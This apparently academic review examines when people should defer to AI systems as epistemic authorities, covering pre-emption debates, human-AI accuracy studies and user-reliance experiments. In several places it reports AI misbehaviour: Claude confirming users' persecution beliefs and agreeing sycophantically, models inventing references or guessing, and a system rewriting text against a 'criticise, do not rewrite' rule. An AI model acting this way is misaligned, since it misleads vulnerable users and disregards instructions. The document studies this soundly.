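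A person's own judgement would still usually be worth something. An AI system can make a mistake even when it has all the evidence, just as a calculator can have a fault, and a mistake is less likely if a second person reaches the same answer. Jäger reports an argument by the philosopher Katherine Dormandy that an authority's word together with a separate good reason supports a belief better than the authority's word alone. Grundmann answers that a layperson may have reached the right view by luck, so she is always safer relying on the expert. That is a good reason for her to put little weight on her own view, but it doesn't show that she should give it none.

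Raz's argument leaves out the option of suspending judgement. Keren points out that someone who withholds belief whenever she and the authority disagree will avoid some errors. Zagzebski replies that the authority can withhold judgement too, so one does best to follow it whether it believes or withholds. This works for a source that admits when it doesn't know. If an AI system answers every question, the person has to decide for herself when to withhold judgement.

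### Lange's three objections

Lange calls the application of this view to machines AI pre-emptionism. It holds that the output of a recognised artificial authority should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. Lange grants that the idea is attractive. Some systems are more accurate than any human expert in a narrow field, don't get tired, and can improve faster than a person. But Lange argues that three familiar objections to pre-emption become stronger when the authority is a machine, and defenders of pre-emption have an answer to each.

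A layperson sometimes has a good reason that an authority hasn't considered. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński couldn't tell whether the instructor knew of his reasons. Lange thinks AI makes this problem worse, because a system with an impressive record can seem infallible, and users may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites some evidence of this attitude from Kapania and colleagues, who found that users in India often treated AI judgements as correct and safe whatever the stakes.

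Grundmann's version of pre-emption largely avoids this objection. An expert's word replaces only the reasons that the expert has already considered, so the engineer's new measurement still counts if the system never received it. In one respect she is better placed than Bocheński was, because she knows what she put in her request and can add the measurement and ask again. However, she can't see how the system uses the measurement, and it may not use it properly. People tend to regard machines as infallible, so there is a real danger that she will ignore her own measurement, but doing so would misapply Grundmann's rule, which tells her to keep using evidence the system lacks.

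**People can keep deferring to bad authorities.** The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that someone raised among extremists will choose extremist authorities, and that pre-emption, which replaces one's own reasons with an authority's word, then forbids that person to use their own reasons against them. Lange argues that AI systems can shape what people see without their noticing, and that these systems show few signs of failure, such as hesitation or incoherence. The second point is less true of language models, which can express doubt and contradict themselves, although how confident an answer sounds may be a poor guide to whether it is right.

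Pre-emptionists disagree about how to handle outrageous advice from an authority. Their test case is a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski says that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority because the advice is outrageous. Grundmann objects that the patient would then be using the very medical opinions that the doctor's word was supposed to replace. He thinks the patient needs independent grounds, and he lists three kinds: other experts disagree, the expert has made a logical mistake, or the claim conflicts with what is known in another field. The patient has never heard of anyone taking 4,000 pills an hour, which suggests that other doctors would disagree.

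Grundmann accepts that these grounds are not always available. In an isolated community with one doctor and no outside information, it could be rational to believe the doctor even when the doctor is wrong. Jäger adds that, by his definition, a misguided leader was never an authority, because authorities must actually know more. He concedes that this doesn't help people who have trusted the wrong person.

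This objection is the most serious of the three for AI, because Grundmann's reply depends on having other sources. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice, and then asks it what most doctors think, has no independent grounds for trusting the advice. Consulting a second model helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Grundmann's rule is therefore reasonable for someone who also reads, talks to colleagues and sees how things turn out, but much less so for someone who gets nearly all her information through one system.

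Someone who drops her own reasons and adopts an authority's answer may end up with a true belief that she can't explain. Lange's example is a doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case led to it. The doctor can usually reconstruct a human specialist's reasoning, but many AI systems return only a verdict, which leaves her with no reasons to replace the ones she gave up.

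Grundmann answers that a layperson who defers to an expert doesn't lose her own reasons. Someone who sees red objects and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them can no longer use their appearance as evidence of their colour, but the objects still look red. In the same way, the layperson can keep her old reasons in mind without relying on them. Grundmann recommends that she accept the expert's answer first and then try to reason her way to it. If her reasoning regularly leads her to the expert's answers, she has become an expert herself and can rely on her own understanding.

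The two sides want different things from an authority. Jäger points out that good teachers want pupils to see where their own reasons go wrong, not simply to replace those reasons with the teacher's conclusions. A system that gives only verdicts can be an authority for a doctor who wants a correct diagnosis, but not for one who wants to understand the disease. Full deference therefore sacrifices understanding rather than accuracy, so the objection doesn't refute the track-record argument.

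### Lange's alternative and how much it differs

Lange proposes that an AI authority's output should add to a person's reasons instead of replacing them. In practice, the person defers to the system by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference if any of four conditions holds. The table applies each condition to the bridge and shows how a pre-emptionist would respond.

| Lange's condition | In the bridge case | What a pre-emptionist can say |
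|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | Its developers tested it only on new steel | It isn't an authority on this question |
| It shows bias or recurring errors | Load tests keep showing that it overrates rusted beams | She should stop regarding it as an authority |
| A comparably reliable source disagrees | The corrosion specialist gives a lower figure | Disagreement among experts is independent evidence |
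| She has reasons it plausibly didn't consider | She has measured the steel herself | Its word never replaced those reasons |

Lange and Grundmann would give the engineer nearly the same advice. When none of the conditions holds, Lange tells her to defer, even if her own reading of the drawings points the other way. When one of them does, Grundmann also lets her depart from the system's answer. Lange's rule is closer to a careful version of pre-emption than the contrast between "contributing" and "replacing" suggests. (Grundmann, in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, defends the view at book length, and also aims to keep experts open to rational scrutiny by laypeople.)

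The two views still differ in two ways that could matter. First, on a total-evidence view, the engineer can become more confident when the system agrees with her and less confident when it doesn't, and can use this to decide what to check. Second, suppose the system's last ten answers all looked wrong to her, but nobody has tested the beams. Lange might allow her to count this as evidence of recurring errors. Grundmann would not, because she judged the answers using the kind of reasoning that the system does better. He would want a load test or another specialist's opinion. The arithmetic mostly supports Grundmann. At the accuracies assumed above, a disagreement is far more often her mistake than the system's, so a run of disagreements gives her reason to get a load test but not yet to trust her own judgement.

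Lange also claims that the account would protect human skill, since people have to stay alert for the four conditions. This seems optimistic, because the engineer can find out what the system was tested on, read its record and hear that a specialist disagrees without doing any load calculations. Only looking for evidence that the system lacks would exercise her own skill, and she might rarely do that. A council that wanted its engineers to keep their skills would have to make them practise, whichever of the two views it adopted.

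For now, it may matter more which systems qualify at all, and Lange says that few do. A system should have shown sustained accuracy in its domain, and its users should have some way to keep checking its reliability and to notice when one of the four conditions holds. Narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical trials come close. A general chatbot consulted about a rare disease usually doesn't, however good its answers are, because perhaps no one has measured how often it is right about that disease.

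### What happens when people can overrule

If people overruled better AI systems only with good reason, a person and a system together should do at least as well as the system alone, but for a long time they usually did worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better.

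When the AI system was more accurate than people, adding a person tended to lower performance. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the system alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the system 69%. They would have gained four percentage points by accepting its answer every time. When people were more accurate than the system, the combination tended to beat both. In a task classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the system alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. An exception to the track-record argument requires that ability.

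These experiments predate most of today's systems, but later results are consistent with them. In the diagnosis trial with both orders, doctors who used a version of GPT-4 came close to the system's own score without exceeding it. However, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged. The two findings are compatible because accepting every answer is a good policy only when the source is the better judge of the question, and people have to establish that first.

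On some medical tests, AI systems now far outperform physicians. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If the errors were independent, cases that only the system got right would outnumber cases that only the physician got right by nearly nine to one among the very hard cases and by about four and a half to one among the emergency cases.

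On cases like these, a generalist who has no further information should almost always prefer the system's diagnosis to her own. But the system's authority depends on who is consulting it. A specialist in the disease might score far above 36%, and could be right to argue carefully with the same diagnosis instead of deferring to it.

Simulation also removes the best reason for overruling the system, which is that the doctor has information the system lacks. In a simulated case, both question the same case file. At a real bedside, the doctor may notice that the patient is limping, or is afraid to answer with a relative in the room, and this may not have been entered into the system. She should first give the system the new fact and see whether its answer changes. If she can't, or if the system doesn't take the fact into account, she has to judge whether that fact alone is strong enough to outweigh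 the system's record. If the system is right 83% of the time and only two diagnoses are in question, the fact would have to be roughly five times as likely under her diagnosis as under the system's. The study supports deferring to the system's judgement of the facts in the file, but doesn't show how often doctors have important facts that are not in it.

### Who issues the hurricane forecast

Weather forecasting is a good field for comparing a system's record with a person's, because people can soon check forecasts against what happened. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model, which the company described in *Nature* that August, makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and that the centre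 ranks it among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the centre's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted the storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

Jäger defines epistemic authority relative to a domain, and these results show why. There is a good case for treating the model as an epistemic authority on where a storm will be in five days. The model and the forecasters are closer to equals on how strong it will be, so neither has much reason to defer to the other. Lowry's comparison also covers only part of one season. A source becomes an authority for someone only once that person has reason to recognise it as one, and in June the forecasters could not have known how far ahead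 the model would be by September.

If the lead holds up over several seasons, the track-record argument implies that the forecasters should adopt the model's five-day path unless they have evidence that wasn't available to the model, such as a measurement from an aircraft that reached the storm after the model had run. They would keep their official authority, since the centre would still issue the forecast under its own name and could still depart from the model. Pre-emption is a view about what to believe, and it doesn't imply that a system should have the power to issue a warning.

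The distinction also affects the people who use the forecast. If the model predicts landfall at a town and the official forecast puts it 100 miles further north, the town's mayor may have good reason to believe the model. But when she decides which roads to close, she also has to consider that the neighbouring towns, the bus companies and the hospitals are working from the official forecast. If each acted on whichever forecast it thought best, two towns could send their traffic towards each other on the same road. The centre's official authority gives her a reason to coordinate her plans with its forecast, even where she has better grounds for believing another one, but no reason to tell residents on the shore that they are safe.

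## Systems that sound like experts and the displacement of judgement

The hurricane centre can compare a model's record with its own before relying on it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually has no record to consult, and has to judge the answer by how it reads. If it reads like an expert's answer, she may trust it for that reason alone. This is the danger of simulated authority, the display of an expert's manner (fluency, confidence, reasons) whether or not the reliability is there. The argument that it displaces people's judgement makes five claims:

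1. Model output carries the signs by which people recognise experts.
2. In models, these signs are a poor guide to reliability.
3. People infer from the signs that the system is an authority.
4. They then stop using their own judgement.
5. So they follow the system even where it is wrong.

Experiments support the last of these claims well, but there is little direct evidence that people infer authority from an expert's manner.

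### The manner of an expert

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) reviews research on how a speaker's manner affects belief. People tend to think a statement is more accurate when it is easy to process, even if experimenters have made it easier artificially. Jurors in a classic mock trial rated more confident witnesses as more credible and more expert. In a later experiment, people were more likely to believe a highly confident eyewitness than a cautious one describing the same accident, and they learned to discount misplaced confidence only through experience.

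These habits usually serve people well, because someone who talks easily about bridges has often worked on them. But a language model can be just as fluent about a bridge it has no data on.

However, people judge expertise by qualifications, reputation, past results and agreement among experts as well as by manner, and a chatbot's prose supplies none of these other cues. According to psychologists' account of the "confidence heuristic", people rely on confidence when they lack stronger cues. The first claim therefore holds mainly for readers who lack other evidence of expertise. For example, a patient typing a question may have only the chatbot's answer, whereas an engineer reading a machine-written assessment of a beam also has the drawings.

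### How often models answer when they don't know

Declining to answer is one of the more useful things an expert can do, because it tells people when to look elsewhere. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models fail to do this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and calculates what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

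guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes questions the model got right, so it measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it should have declined. It varies widely between models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%, and its Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%.

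Suppose that two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. The one with a guessing rate of 59% also gives about 24 wrong answers, so 72% of its answers are right. The one with a rate of 4% gives about two wrong answers, so 97% of its answers are right. Both models answer the same number of questions correctly, but only with the second is the fact that it gave an answer a good sign that the answer is right.

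A model that knows more isn't necessarily better at declining to answer when it doesn't know. On the same test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The published scores imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly. Its net score was higher because it answered only about 5% wrongly, compared with about 22% for Fable 5.1.

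Models guess partly because most tests reward it. If a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank, guessing can only raise a model's score. Artificial Analysis (2025) designed its test to remove this incentive. When a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, a model that has probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is above one half.

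The best objection to the second claim is that the problem varies between models and can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% to 51% between two OpenAI models. A rate of 4% also shows that guessing isn't inevitable in language models. So the claim is true of only some leading models, although a user can rarely tell from a single answer which kind she has. The test is also limited to hard questions, since Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy, and it records whether a model answered but not how sure the answer sounded.

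### From manner to authority

Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps written in words, before they answer. Products often show users these steps or a summary of them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this display encourages people to defer to the system. A sentence such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" looks like a person thinking, so the system seems able to reason on a user's behalf. People who also believe that computers are more objective and intelligent than themselves have a motive to let it.

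The paper makes an argument and reviews other people's studies, but reports no new data. Its conclusion is more cautious than its title. Lack and colleagues say that visible reasoning does not necessarily increase deference, because people don't defer to everything that seems to think. We assume a stranger on a bus can think, for example, but few of us would ask them to calculate a dose of medicine. In the paper's account, the appearance of thought makes deference possible, but people defer because they believe the system knows more than they do.

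Some of the studies Lack and colleagues cite bear directly on the third claim. The closest to a test is Ding and colleagues (2025), which they cite as evidence that a supposed explanation can increase trust even when its content is random and unrelated to the answer. In a medical study, some participants who saw explanations that contradicted known facts responded that "the model must know something I don't". Other studies found that explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

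Lack and colleagues also report that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check its source. This is weaker evidence, because someone who wanted to know the length of a film may not care enough to check, whatever she thinks of the summary's authority.

Visible reasoning is also an unreliable sign, since experiments have found that the displayed steps don't always match the process that produced the answer. A doctor who finds the steps sensible may think she has checked the diagnosis, when she has only checked the text that accompanies it. She may also generalise too far. Lack and colleagues give the example of people who see that a system detects pneumonia well on chest scans and then assume it is good at diagnosing rarer conditions.

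People may also rely on these systems because the systems have worked for them before. Lack and colleagues point out that people decide whether to trust a coffee machine by whether the coffee is ready in the morning. Similarly, someone whose chatbot has given her hundreds of useful answers has a reason to trust it that has nothing to do with its style. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving people the same wrong answer in different forms, such as a bare figure and the conclusion of a page of confident reasoning. If people accepted both equally often, style would matter less than the argument implies.

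### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do when an AI answer is available. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people in total, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Participants solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a similar puzzle, a notebook and a pen cost £11 together, and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs £1, but it costs 50p.

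Most participants could consult a chat assistant running on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 worked without it. In the second, about half the participants had at most 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, about half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right.

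| Experiment and condition | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Second, 30-second limit | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the second and third experiments, the figures without AI come from one puzzle that each participant solved alone. The second experiment's figures with AI cover only people who opened the chat at least twice, which makes the assistant's influence look larger than in the other two experiments.

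In the first experiment, people opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the assistant's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Having the assistant also raised their confidence from 65 to 77 on a scale of 0 to 100, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers. The third experiment asked about confidence after every puzzle, and people were about as confident when the assistant had been wrong as when it had been right.

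The time limit lowered accuracy with and without the assistant. It also made people less able to recover from bad advice. When people consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer, they rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves 20% of the time across all three experiments, but only 6% of the time under time pressure. The limit did not clearly make people more likely to follow bad advice, since they followed about 75% of the wrong answers without a limit and 72% with one.

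Rewards and feedback had a larger effect. People who received them rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduced uncritical reliance without eliminating it. But in the table, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group with rewards and feedback, compared with about 12 points in the control group. People in the group with rewards and feedback were better at the puzzles, so they had more right answers to lose. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because participants received both or neither.

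### Whether following means not thinking

Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps reasoning about it. When people consulted the AI assistant and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following the wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and finding the right one as offloading. By this measure, 73% of these cases were surrender.

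The measure records people's answers but not how they reached them. Someone could work on the notebook puzzle, arrive at £1, see that the assistant gave the same answer, and submit it. She would count as having surrendered, although the mistake came from her own judgement.

The first experiment allows a rough estimate of how common this was. For every 100 puzzles on which the assistant was set to be wrong, people opened the chat on 53 and followed its answer on 42. But they made only about 14 more mistakes than people who had no assistant. So in around two-thirds of the cases in which people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong anyway. (The estimate is rough because seeing a wrong answer may also have prompted a few people to think harder and get the puzzle right.)

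The other third is still a serious effect. Shaw and Nave assigned the conditions at random, so we can be confident that the assistant caused the extra mistakes. This is strong evidence for the fifth claim. The evidence for the fourth claim is weaker. People rejected 20% of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones, so at least some of them were still judging what they read.

The experiments also don't show why people followed the assistant. It explained every answer, so there were no answers without explanations to compare. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the assistant's wrong answers, but that trust could have come from good experiences with other chatbots just as easily as from this one's confident manner.

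### Whether it was reasonable to follow

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a better source can be the best policy. Their own figures support this. In the first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. If an assistant is right with probability q, and people go on treating it the same way, having it changes their accuracy by

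25.2q − 14.3(1 − q) points

This is positive whenever q is above about 36%. Although the rigged assistant was right about half the time, people who had it scored about 5 points higher on average than people who didn't. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, the gain would be about 21 points. Participants also had some reason to expect a reliable assistant, since the researchers had to instruct GPT-4o to give the wrong answers. They may therefore have made the extra mistakes by following a sensible policy.

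This reply justifies people's behaviour better than their confidence. Access to the assistant raised accuracy by about 5 points but confidence by about 12, so people became more overconfident. In the third experiment, people who received feedback after every puzzle still followed 58% of the assistant's wrong answers. But they had only six puzzles to learn how often the assistant failed, and they might have become more careful in a longer experiment.

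Puzzles also differ from professional work. The wrong answers in these experiments were tempting, and participants had neither training in the subject nor evidence of their own. Lack and colleagues cite experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. In those, explanations written by a language model increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Expertise therefore seems to offer some protection, but it doesn't make people immune, since the recruiters who blindly followed a more accurate AI system's recommendations were doing a version of their ordinary job.

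### What 1.5 million conversations contain

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of displaced judgement in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. In a validation test, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

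About 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude had severe potential for distorting the user's beliefs about reality. In a typical group of these conversations, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude treated ordinary events as proof of this, using words such as "CONFIRMED". The rate is low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that it would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million daily.

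"Potential" here means that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, not that it did harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands her illness. This gives the doctor the potential to mislead her, but most doctors don't. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what a user already believed, whether she accepted what Claude wrote, or what she did next. Their definition of severe potential includes fabricated information, so a conversation in which Claude invented a reference could count even if the user noticed at once.

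The researchers also looked for direct signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" or reporting that they had acted on the belief. They found these signs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because someone who is misled and then closes the window leaves no sign.

Users treated Claude as an authority to a severe degree in about 1 conversation in 3,900, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. That figure is a poor measure of the third claim because "severe" meant treating the system as a sovereign or divine authority, for example by calling it "Master" and asking permission for everyday decisions. The classifier also wrongly included users who made Claude call *them* "Master", which was the second most common pattern in a closer look at 539 conversations. Milder cases, such as telling Claude "you're the expert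 on this", are closer to the deference that concerns us here, and they occurred in about 1 conversation in 175. That rate still omits users who accepted an answer as an expert's without saying so.

Conversations in which users treated Claude as an authority were also more likely to show signs that the users had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. The displacement argument predicts this, but it is only a correlation. Vulnerable people might be more likely both to look for an authority and to be misled. The same AI model also rated both how users treated Claude and whether they showed these signs, which could have contributed to the correlation.

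Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought, and much more rarely by inventing information. This doesn't fit the displacement argument very well, because a user whose suspicions Claude confirms keeps her own judgement and loses a possible check on it. The argument better fits cases in which users asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" about a relationship and accepted the verdict. Severe potential for distorted value judgements of this sort appeared in about 1 conversation in 2,100.

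Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of favourable ratings than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret, but stayed above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief. People who choose to rate conversations may not be typical users, and they rated whole conversations rather than single answers. But the last result is easy to understand, since people who believe something false don't know it is false. A company that relied on ratings to find such cases would miss them, and if it trained its models to earn higher ratings, it might produce more of them.

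### Epistemia, a rival diagnosis

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the displacement argument is wrong to treat the problem as misplaced trust, which would disappear if people deferred only to trustworthy systems. They use the term Epistemia for a condition in which plausible text takes the place of evaluation, so that a person has an answer without having judged it. Readers had to compare the documents a search engine listed, but a language model gives them one finished answer, which usually leaves out any disagreement between the sources.

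Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat misplaced authority as a separate problem that can make Epistemia worse. Someone who trusts the wrong authority has chosen badly among sources that could deserve trust. They argue that a language model can't be such a source, because it has no beliefs to form, test or revise and only produces likely continuations of text. On this view, better accuracy wouldn't cure Epistemia. If the engineer copies the right figure for a rusted beam from the system's report, nothing is wrong with the result under the displacement argument. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would say that she has skipped the evaluation, and that people will skip it more often as systems become more persuasive.

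Parts of this thesis are too strong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that language models can't withhold judgement and must always answer, but a model with a guessing rate of 4% declines nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong. They anticipate this objection and argue that a phrase such as "I'm not sure" is only more text, with no doubt behind it. That may be true, but readers can still use the phrase to decide when to look elsewhere, provided it appears when the model is likely to be wrong.

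They also say that search tools and databases make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". This overlooks tools that evaluate claims. When a model writes a proof in Lean, for example, the kernel checks the proof and rejects invalid steps, even if the model hasn't tested the claim.

The thesis is more convincing as a claim about the person. Someone who receives only a conclusion may not notice when new facts undermine it, like the doctor in Lange's example who accepts a diagnosis without its reasons. Encyclopedias have always had the same effect on readers who look up a single fact. But their editors had at least weighed the evidence, and few people consulted one for every decision at work.

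The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. If the problem is misplaced trust, developers should make models sound sure only when they are likely to be right. If the problem is Epistemia, this change would give people even less reason to evaluate what they read, and it would be better for the system to show them conflicting sources and let them draw their own conclusions.

An experiment could help decide between the two. Researchers could give one group of engineers an accurate and suitably cautious answer about a bridge, and another group the measurements and reports behind it. Both groups would learn a new fact that changes the answer, such as a crack in one of the supports. If the first group revised its conclusion just as well as the second, accurate systems would remove most of the danger. If the first group did worse, people would be losing something even when the system was right.

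## Whether roles can be negotiated with an AI system

Someone who worries about deferring too much to a chatbot can decide in advance what to use it for. The engineer might let it criticise her reports but never draft them. If this limit is an agreement with the system, she can expect the system to keep it, but if it is only an instruction, she has to make sure the system keeps following it.

Yang and Ma (2026), in *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction*, interviewed 31 academics about how they use AI in research and teaching. They coded how each academic judged the system's output, what kind of trust they placed in it, and what standing they kept as someone who knows the subject. They identified five relationships. The invented examples below show how each might look for a historian writing a book about a failed canal company.

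| Relationship | What the historian does | Who holds the roles |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic abstention | Keeps AI away from anything that bears on her argument | She holds all four |
| Instrumental reliance | Has the system put 300 footnotes into the publisher's style | She holds all four, and the system does clerical work |
| Contingent delegation | Has it translate Dutch letters, then checks every passage she quotes with a colleague who reads Dutch | The system generates and the colleague verifies |
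| Co-agency collaboration | Trades explanations and objections with it to work out why the company failed | Both generate and criticise |
| Authority displacement | Accepts its explanation over her own reading of the company's accounts | The system is the epistemic authority |

The same historian could have all five relationships in one week, since Yang and Ma found that they depend on the task. Thirty-one interviews can't show how common each relationship is, and people may not describe their habits accurately. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) argues that the relationship people describe can differ from the one they act out, mostly without their noticing. A historian who calls the system a tool may still adopt its explanation of the company's failure.

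Yang and Ma write that academics "negotiate" these relationships, but the historian in the table decides every arrangement herself. She doesn't need the system's consent to start or stop using it to translate letters.

### Zhai's three contracts

Zhai makes the stronger claim that users and generative systems negotiate three implicit contracts. The epistemic contract covers what to trust and what counts as knowledge. A student sets its terms when she decides whether to accept ChatGPT's account of photosynthesis or check it. The agency contract covers who does the thinking, including who produces ideas, who evaluates them and who decides that the work is finished. The accountability contract covers who gets the credit, what the student must disclose and who is responsible for mistakes. People rarely state these terms and often notice them only when something goes wrong.

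The theory helps separate problems that people often lump together as over-reliance. A student who believes a false answer has a problem with the epistemic contract. One who hands in correct work but learns nothing has a problem with the agency contract, and one who hides the system's part in an essay has a problem with the accountability contract. Zhai suggests a different remedy for each: showing uncertainty more clearly, asking students to explain why they accepted or rejected an answer, and prompting them to disclose their use of AI.

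Zhai illustrates the theory with two vignettes about existing classroom systems, and presents them as composites rather than new data. In one, an AI speaker joins three or four trainee teachers as a fellow student, and they take turns explaining parts of the material to each other. In the other, a system called ArgueAgent pairs students who disagree about a scientific phenomenon. When their discussion stalls, it prompts them to take part, clarifies their positions or challenges their reasoning.

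The vignettes show how the theory would describe a classroom, but they are not evidence that users negotiate. If anything, they suggest that users do not, because designers decided that the speaker would act as a peer, and ArgueAgent's software determines when it challenges a student. The students could ignore either system, but they had no way to propose different terms.

The three contracts also have different parties. A student who hands in an essay owes her school, not ChatGPT, an honest account of who wrote it, so the accountability contract is between people. The epistemic contract is closer to a policy she adopts on her own. Only the agency contract, which divides the work, looks like an arrangement between her and the system.

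### What negotiation requires

In the strict sense, parties negotiate when each can make proposals and refuse the other's, and any agreement binds both. A driver who learns that her brakes are weak and leaves more room has adjusted to her car without negotiating with it. Much of what Zhai calls negotiation is this kind of adjustment, in which users learn from repeated experience what a system is good for.

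*Walking Together* (1990), by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, helps to explain what a binding agreement involves. If two people are out on a walk together and one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain, which she wouldn't be if they merely happened to be going the same way. Gilbert explains this entitlement by a joint commitment, which the two people make together and neither can cancel alone.

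The philosopher Michael Bratman explains acting together in terms of plans rather than obligations. According to *Shared Intention* (1993), two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends that they do so through the other's intention and through plans that fit together, and both know all this. If one insists on painting the whole house red and the other insists on blue, they don't share the intention.

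In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan argue that speakers build common ground, the information they share and know they share. To add something to it, the speaker and listener both need evidence that the listener has understood well enough for their present purpose. A relevant next step is stronger evidence than a nod.

### "Criticise, do not rewrite"

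Suppose the engineer asks an AI system to criticise her bridge report but not to rewrite any of it. The system replies that it will only point out problems, and it does so for 19 turns. Then she mentions that the paragraph about the supports still seems unclear, and the system rewrites it. The system may have broken an agreement or followed an instruction badly.

On Clark's account, the engineer and the system had some common ground. Nineteen turns of criticism are much better evidence of understanding than the system's opening reply. But two colleagues could have had the same misunderstanding, because the engineer never made clear whether suggesting a better sentence counts as rewriting, and her last message could be read as a request for help.

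On Bratman's account, a colleague who shared the engineer's intention would notice that her latest message seemed to conflict with her earlier rule, and would ask whether she wanted to change it. A system that does whatever the latest message seems to request has no plan that fits with hers, even if its earlier replies suited her. She can test for this without knowing whether the system has intentions, by making an ambiguous request and seeing whether it asks about the rule.

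The answer is clearest on Gilbert's account, under which a joint commitment would bind the engineer too, so she couldn't cancel it alone. But she can tell the system at any time to forget the rule and rewrite the whole report, and few people would think that she had wronged it or needed its consent. An arrangement that only one side can cancel at will is an instruction, which the system in this case followed badly.

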